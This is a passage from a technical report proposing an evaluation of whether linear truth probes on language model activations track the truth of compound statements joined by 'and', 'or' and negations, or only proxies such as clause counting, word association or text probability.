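*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) applied patching to "or" in ordinary language, using lists that name the same item twice without being redundant because each mention belongs to a different context. Copying in activations from a sentence with two different items changed which continuation the models preferred, so the models had linked each item to its own context. The study didn't examine whether the sentences were true.

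No comparable experiment seems to exist for statements such as "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Peru". Marks and Tegmark didn't use their "and" and "or" statements to find or test directions in the steering experiments. Probes can read the truth of many compound statements, but it is unknown whether models use that information when judging those statements.

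## An evaluation that separates truth from plausibility

A probe that only counts true clauses can look perfect on "and" and on "or" if researchers score the two separately. To detect such a probe, a test has to join the same clauses with each connective and compare the scores directly. The test below is this report's own proposal and has no results yet. It needs a list of well-known facts, an open-weight model and a linear probe. Its main measure is how much higher "or" statements score than "and" statements when exactly one clause is true.

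### Six hypotheses and what they predict

The test compares six accounts of what a probe's score tracks. Each is scaled so that its highest score is 1 and its lowest is 0.

- **Propositional truth:** whether the whole statement is true.
- **Text probability:** the log probability that the model assigns to the statement.
- **Association:** the share of city–country pairs in the statement that belong together.
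- **Clause sum:** the share of clauses that are true, whatever joins them.
- **Last clause:** whether the last clause is true.
- **Assertability:** whether the statement is true and nothing it normally suggests is false. The table uses the suggestion "not both".

A and B are affirmative claims such as "Paris is in France". Each cell lists the predicted scores when both are true, only A is true, only B is true, and neither is true. A "not" that covers the whole statement doesn't affect the clause sum or the last clause, but a "not" inside a clause does.

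| Statement | Truth | Association | Clause sum | Last clause | Assertability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A or B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| A or B or both | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Not both A and B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
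| Neither A nor B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Not A, or not B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Not A, and not B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The table has no column for text probability because the researcher can measure it for every statement. Within each kind of statement, text probability will probably give the same ranking as association, with a different constant added for each kind because some phrases are rarer than others.

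Association and the clause sum make the same predictions in the first five rows and differ only on the negated clauses in the last two. Averaging the two mixed cases would make the last-clause hypothesis look like the clause sum, so a researcher should report those cases separately.

### Building the statements

The facts can come from Marks and Tegmark's list of cities with more than 500,000 people, which leaves out city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" isn't especially likely to be true.

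Poulis and colleagues' version has 1,594 statements, two for each of 797 cities. About 300 cities could be used to train the probe, 100 to set the layer and threshold, and 400 to form 200 test pairs. Each pair gives four combinations of true and false clauses. Every combination should appear in both clause orders, because *France or Spain or Germany or France* found that models are sensitive to the order of items joined by "or", although the order makes no logical difference.

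| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| And | It is the case both that A and that B. |
| Or | It is the case that A or that B. |
| Either … or | It is the case either that A or that B. |
| Or both | It is the case that A or that B, or both. |
| Not both | It is not the case both that A and that B. |
| Neither … nor | It is the case neither that A nor that B. |
| Not A, or not B | It is the case that not-A or that not-B. |
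| Not A, and not B | It is the case both that not-A and that not-B. |

In the last two rows, "not-A" stands for a negated clause such as "the city of Paris is not in France". Eight forms, four combinations and two orders make 64 statements per pair, or 12,800 in total.

The last two forms are there because of De Morgan's laws:

$$\neg(A\wedge B)=\neg A\vee\neg B,\qquad \neg(A\vee B)=\neg A\wedge\neg B.$$

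"Not both A and B" always has the same truth value as "not A, or not B". A truth probe should give the two the same score, apart from a constant difference due to wording. When A and B are both true, the clause sum gives the first statement its highest score and the second its lowest.

Tautologies and contradictions add another check. "Paris is in France or Paris is not in France" is true, and so is the same sentence about Australia. With "and" in place of "or", both are false. Each of the four sentences has exactly one true clause, so adding up the truth values of the clauses can't separate the true sentences from the false ones. A probe that relies on word association would separate the France sentences from the Australia ones. A probe that detects only "and" or "or" would still pass, so the set also needs "It is not the case both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France",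 which is true but contains "and".

The clauses can also be claims the model has too little information to classify, such as "It rained in Paris on 3 March 1702." *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* would label this claim neither true nor false for the model. Yet "It rained in Paris on 3 March 1702 or it did not" is true whatever the weather was, so a probe can't classify it correctly by adding up the model's information about each clause.

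Statements that join facts about two unrelated cities with "or" sound odd, which may affect the scores. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, faced the same problem when they combined questions about future events. They had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each logical rule. A second set of statements, filtered the same way, would show whether the results depend on how odd the statements sound.

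### Matching text probability

A researcher can match statements on text probability by choosing pairs of one true and one false statement with nearly equal log probabilities. The researcher can even choose false statements that are more probable than the true ones, since a true statement about a little-known city can be less probable than a false one about Paris.

This works only for the probability of the whole text. In affirmative statements about well-known facts, the city is nearly always more strongly associated with its true country than with a false one, so true and false statements can't be matched on association. The mixed cases avoid this because switching between "and" and "or" changes the truth value but not the city–country pairs.

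### Checking what the model knows

If the model can't correctly locate a city, a low probe score for a true statement about it is uninformative. Before building any compounds, the researcher should ask the model whether each city is in its own country and whether it is in the country named in the false statement, and keep only cities for which both answers are right. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. With three wordings of each question, it would get all six right once in 64 times if the guesses were independent.

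The model should also label the compound statements as true or false, and the researcher should keep the ones it gets wrong because they show how it interprets "or". *OrLog* (2026), a study of search queries built from logical conditions, reports that models tended to treat "or" as "and", rejecting items that met only one of two conditions. If the model being tested does this, a probe that tracks its labels perfectly will fail on "or" statements with only one true part.

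*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that models were less likely to infer "not both" from "or" after thinking step by step. In their written reasoning, the models often raised the "not both" reading early and rejected it before the final answer. The study recommends reporting which reading a model chose alongside its accuracy, since both readings are legitimate. A probe uses the activation from before any such reasoning, so the fairest comparison is with the model's immediate answers.

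### The mixed-case statistic

Let $\bar s^{\,\text{or}}_k$ be the probe's average score for "or" statements with $k$ true clauses, and define $\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_k$ in the same way. The main statistic takes the difference between "or" and "and" in mixed cases and subtracts the average difference in the other cases:

$$M=\frac{\big(\bar s^{\,\text{or}}_1-\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_1\big)-\tfrac12\Big[\big(\bar s^{\,\text{or}}_2-\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_2\big)+\big(\bar s^{\,\text{or}}_0-\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_0\big)\Big]}{\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_2-\bar s^{\,\text{and}}_0}$$

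The denominator is the gap between "and" statements with two true clauses and those with none. Dividing by it makes $M$ comparable across probes with different scales. If the denominator is close to zero, the probe doesn't work on "and" either, and $M$ is meaningless.

| What the score tracks | "And" with 2, 1, 0 true | "Or" with 2, 1, 0 true | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | $1-\tfrac12(0+0)=1$ |
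| Clause sum, with "or" raised by 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.3 | $0.3-\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0$ |
| "Or" as "one but not both" | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | $1-\tfrac12(-1+0)=1.5$ |

The second row is clause counting with a bonus for "or", the shortcut that a common threshold can't detect. The bonus is the same for any number of true clauses, so it cancels out of $M$. Unequal steps in the score cancel too. If the first false clause lowers the score much more than the second, as in the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, it does so equally for "and" and "or".

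The calculation must use the raw weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$, not the probability the probe derives from it. Suppose a clause-counting probe has raw scores of 1, −1 and −3 for "and" with two, one and no true clauses, and 3, 1 and −1 for "or". Then $M$ is 0. If the logistic function first converts these scores to probabilities, $M$ becomes 0.35. With raw scores three times as large, it would be 0.90, and the clause counter would look almost like a truth probe.

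Two hundred pairs are enough to tell these values apart. Suppose individual scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of half the "and" gap. Because $M$ averages over both clause orders and both mixed cases, its standard deviation for one pair is then 0.5, and its standard error for 200 pairs is about $0.5/\sqrt{200}\approx0.035$. The researcher should estimate the standard error by resampling whole pairs, since the statements within a pair share their facts.

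### Isolating the exclusive reading

Using statements of the form "A or B or both" in the formula, in place of "A or B", shows whether an exclusive reading of "or" inflated the result. If the score followed that reading, $M$ should fall from 1.5 to 1. If it tracked truth, $M$ should stay at 1, and if it tracked the clause sum, $M$ should stay at 0. Adding "or both" changes the words just before the full stop, where the probe reads, but a shift that affects all these statements equally cancels out.

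The comparison matters even when $M$ for plain "or" is exactly 1, because a score that is two parts exclusive truth and one part clause sum would also give $\tfrac23(1.5)+\tfrac13(0)=1$. Adding "or both" would lower that score's $M$ to 0.67. A separate comparison of plain "or" with "either … or" would show whether "either" encourages the exclusive reading.

The other inference from "or" is that the speaker doesn't know which clause is true. If this lowered the score of every "or" statement to 0, $M$ would be 0.5, and adding "or both" wouldn't change it. An even mixture of truth and the clause sum also gives 0.5, so the average score for each combination has to be reported with $M$. These averages distinguish the two cases, because in the mixture, "or" statements with two true clauses still score well above those with none.

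The same formula works for negated compounds if "not both" replaces "or" and "neither" replaces "and" in the numerator. The denominator stays the same. A probe that tracks truth again gets 1, and one that tracks the clause sum gets 0. A probe that handles the connectives correctly but ignores the outer "not" treats "not both" as "and" and "neither" as "or", so it gets −1. This would be the compound version of the inversion researchers see with negated atomic statements.

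### Training the probe without compounds

The probe should train only on atomic statements, half of them affirmative and half negated. Pairing each of 300 training cities with one true and one false country, in both polarities, gives 1,200 statements. Balancing the polarities removes the polarity-sensitive component, and leaving out compounds keeps the probe from learning to score statements higher because they contain "or". The main probe should use difference of means, with logistic regression as a check.

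No fact should appear in both training and testing, even in a different form. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier trained only on the wording of affirmative city statements scored 35% on their negations, well below chance. It had memorized which city and country went with which label, and adding "not" flips the label. Marks and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-70B scored 37% on the same transfer. Memorized facts can therefore produce what looks like an inverted truth direction.

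The rule for choosing a layer needs to be set in advance, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. Dies and colleagues fit a probe at every layer, choose the one with the lowest log loss on separate calibration statements, and use it for all later tests. The same rule would work here, with atomic statements of both polarities for calibration. The threshold would be set halfway between the average scores of true and false calibration statements and kept fixed for all eight forms. Accuracy at this threshold would show whether a probe that ranks statements well within each form also puts them on a common scale across forms.

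The main result would come from the chosen layer, but the researcher should report $M$ at every layer. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer with the best separation varies by task, and in Marks and Tegmark's plots the separation appeared later for conjunctions than for simpler statements. The best layer for atomic statements may therefore come before the model has finished combining two clauses. In that case $M$ would start near 0 and rise toward 1 in later layers. If $M$ stayed near 0 at every layer, that would be much stronger evidence against the truth hypothesis.

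The whole procedure should run twice, once on bare statements and once with a question about whether the statement is correct. Each version needs its own probe, because the question changes the truth direction.

### Separating truth from log probability

The mixed-case statistic can be computed from log probabilities as well as from probe scores. If log probabilities gave an $M$ near 1, a probe that tracked log probability would pass the test. This could happen if the model has learned that people who write "either" usually follow a false clause with a true one.

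A regression uses all the statements at once:

$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_T T_i+\beta_L L_i+\beta_C C_i+\gamma_{f(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score of statement $i$, $T_i$ is 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, $L_i$ is its log probability, $C_i$ is the share of its clauses that are true, and $\gamma_{f(i)}$ is a constant for its form. If the probe tracks truth, $\beta_T$ should be large and the coefficients on $L_i$ and $C_i$ should be small.

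The regression needs both affirmative and negated statements. A correlation of $r$ between two predictors multiplies the standard errors of their coefficients by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For Marks and Tegmark's affirmative city statements, where $r$ is 0.85, the standard errors nearly double. Adding the negated statements, where $r$ is −0.63, lowers the pooled correlation to about 0.11 if log probability varies by the same amount in both sets, and the standard errors then hardly grow.

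A large $\beta_T$ would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because log probability measures plausibility imperfectly. $\beta_T$ will include the effect of any plausibility that log probability misses and that correlates with truth. The mixed-case statistic is better in this respect because it compares statements with the same clauses.

### Controls for the probe and the wording

The evaluation should repeat the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Bao and colleagues found that probes on such a copy scored close to chance on atomic statements. The same result on compound statements would show that probes cannot get the answers from the test's structure alone.

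A classifier that sees only words and word sequences provides another floor. In *How High Is 0.6?*, such a classifier reached 56% on Marks and Tegmark's "and" set and 53% on their "or" set, but 99% on "x is larger than y", where the numbers nearly determine the answer. Number comparisons would therefore be a poor choice for this test. The same study suggests reporting how much of the range above the floor a probe covers:

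$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

With a ceiling of 100%, a probe with 90% accuracy on "or" would have $U=(0.90-0.53)/(1-0.53)\approx0.79$.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different problem, that a probe may learn a task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorizing the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and predicted the random labels with 71.2% accuracy, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but predicted the random labels with 92.8% accuracy, so its selectivity was only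 4.5 points.

Giving each city a random label wouldn't be useful here, because no city appears in both training and testing and any probe would score at chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that are easier to adapt. Its probes read activations along a chain of reasoning, where position alone could predict the label. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For truth probes, the form of the statement can replace position. The first control then measures how well a probe can recognize the form, and the second should reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

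A further control applies to probes trained on compound statements. Two clauses can be true or false in four combinations, and joining them with "and" or "or" gives eight kinds of statement, four of which are true. There are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four, and one of them separates the true statements from the false ones. A researcher can train a probe on each split and see whether the probe for truth performs better than the others.

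A weighted sum of the two clauses and the connective is enough to produce seven of the 35 splits. Three of these depend only on the first clause, the second clause or the connective. The other four are majority votes, including truth, since a compound statement is true when at least two of three conditions hold: the first clause is true, the second clause is true, and the connective is "or". If probes learn only these seven splits, the model may represent the clauses and the connective without combining them. Probes that learn all 35 equally well can read almost any combination from the activations, as Marks found with exclusive-ors, so their success on truth doesn't distinguish it from the other splits.

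### Why clause scores shouldn't simply be multiplied

The loss terms proposed after the TruthfulQA experiment treat the clauses as independent, so that "A and B" should score $p(A)\,p(B)$. This fails when B is the negation of A. If the model gives "it rained" and "it did not rain" 0.5 each, independence gives 0.25 for "it rained and it did not", which should be 0, and 0.75 for "it rained or it did not", which should be 1.

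The correct product rule uses the probability of B given A:

$$P(A\wedge B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to check whether a model's confidence in a multi-step question is consistent with its confidence in the steps. A researcher could estimate $P(B\mid A)$ from the probe's score for B after the model has read A as a premise. This estimate would be noisy, because irrelevant premises strongly moved the scores in Schouten and colleagues' experiments.

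Without any assumption about how the clauses are related, probability theory gives only bounds:

$$\max\{0,\,P(A)+P(B)-1\}\le P(A\wedge B)\le\min\{P(A),P(B)\}$$

$$\max\{P(A),P(B)\}\le P(A\vee B)\le\min\{1,\,P(A)+P(B)\}$$

The upper bound for "and" holds because a conjunction can't be more probable than either clause. The lower bound follows from

$$P(A\wedge B)+P(A\vee B)=P(A)+P(B),$$

since $P(A\vee B)$ can't exceed 1. If the clauses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, "and" can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and "or" anywhere from 0.7 to 1, while the product rule insists on 0.42 and 0.88. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) shows that the bounds can't be tightened, because for every value between them there are events that have exactly that joint probability.

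A loss can penalize a probe only when it breaks these rules:

$$L_{\text{bounds}}=\max\{0,\,p(A\wedge B)-\min\{p(A),p(B)\}\}^2+\max\{0,\,p(A)+p(B)-1-p(A\wedge B)\}^2$$

$$L_{\text{sum}}=\big[p(A\wedge B)+p(A\vee B)-p(A)-p(B)\big]^2$$

Both terms are necessary. A probe that gives every compound the average of its clause scores has an $L_{\text{sum}}$ of zero, because its scores for "and" and "or" add up to $p(A)+p(B)$. $L_{\text{bounds}}$ penalizes this probe when one clause scores 1 and the other 0, because it gives "and" a score of 0.5, which is higher than the score of the false clause. But a probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies both terms, so the loss still needs a term that rewards confidence. The product rule penalizes that probe, but only because the rule wrongly assumes that the clauses are independent.

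Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, give a more general method. They measure how far a set of scores lies from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability:

$$L^*(q)=\min_{p\ \text{coherent}}\ \sum_i \ell(p_i,q_i)$$

With $\ell(p,q)=2(p-q)^2$ and only a statement and its negation, this loss equals the consistency loss of contrast-consistent search. It also applies to larger sets of statements. If A is true and B is false, a probe that averages over clauses gives A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The nearest coherent scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so each score is off by 0.25 and the loss is $4\times2\times0.25^2=0.5$. Hess and Levine discuss several ways to extend the confidence term, since the original applies only to a pair.

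For well-known facts, the choice between the product and the bounds makes little difference. If one clause scores 1 and the other 0, both rules require 0 for "and" and 1 for "or". The choice matters for statements the model is unsure about, which are also the ones people would most like a truth probe for.

Training on such rules may not help much. Paleka and colleagues built a forecasting system that adjusted a language model's predictions to satisfy some consistency rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. But forecasters that were more consistent to begin with tended to be more accurate. This suggests using the rules to evaluate a probe, or training on some and testing on others. For example, a probe trained on the "and" and "or" rules should be tested on "neither" and the De Morgan pairs.

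A violation may come from incoherent beliefs in the model rather than an error in the probe. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is unclear why a language model's beliefs should be coherent, because a model that accurately reflects incoherent training data should have incoherent beliefs. Coherence also doesn't show that a probe has found the truth, since a probe for what is true in a consistent work of fiction would satisfy every rule in this section.

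### How to read the results

The table gives the ideal values of $M$ for the main hypotheses and for three other possible patterns. The last column describes a sign that helps distinguish hypotheses with the same values.

| What the score tracks | "Or" | "Or both" | "Not both" and "neither" | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | De Morgan pairs score alike |
| Association | 0 | 0 | 0 | Negating both clauses leaves the ranking unchanged |
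| Clause sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | Negating both clauses reverses the ranking |
| Last clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | Swapping the clauses changes mixed cases |
| Truth plus "not both" | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | "Or" scores low with two true clauses |
| Truth plus "the speaker is unsure" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | "Or" always scores low |
| Whether any clause is false | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mixed cases score as low as two false clauses |
| Truth, ignoring an outer "not" | 1 | 1 | −1 | "Neither" scores highest with two true clauses |

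Negated compounds get 1.5 because saying "not both" suggests that the speaker thinks one of the claims is true. Text probability isn't in the table because its values depend on the model.

Values close to 1 in all three columns, a large truth coefficient in the regression, and higher scores for tautologies than for contradictions would together be strong evidence that the probe isn't tracking association, the clause sum or text probability. It could still be tracking common belief, which agrees with truth on all these statements. These results also wouldn't show that the model uses the direction, but the mixed cases would supply the prompt pairs needed to test that by patching.

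An $M$ near 0 for "or" counts against the truth hypothesis only if the model classifies the same statements correctly. If the model answers "false" to mixed "or" statements, it may be treating "or" as "and", and the probe may be tracking that interpretation accurately. If the model answers correctly and $M$ is still near 0 at every layer, the direction from atomic statements doesn't represent the truth of compounds. The model might represent that truth along another direction, or compute it only when it is prompted for an answer. A probe trained on compounds would help decide between these possibilities, provided truth stood out among the 35 splits.

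If the probe succeeded on "or" but the value for the negated compounds were −1, the result would be harder to explain. It would mean the model combines two clauses correctly along this direction but handles an outer "not" somewhere else. The value might rise from −1 to 1 across the layer sweep, as it does for atomic statements when the general direction overtakes the polarity-sensitive one.

Accuracy on "or" statements with two true clauses should be reported separately, because an exclusive reading of "or" would make them false and the results can't settle which reading is right. The "or both" versions avoid this dispute, so they are a better basis for a single accuracy figure. Truth tables and most theories of meaning also agree about "and", "not both" and "neither" for facts about where cities are. The test leaves out "if", which has no agreed truth table.
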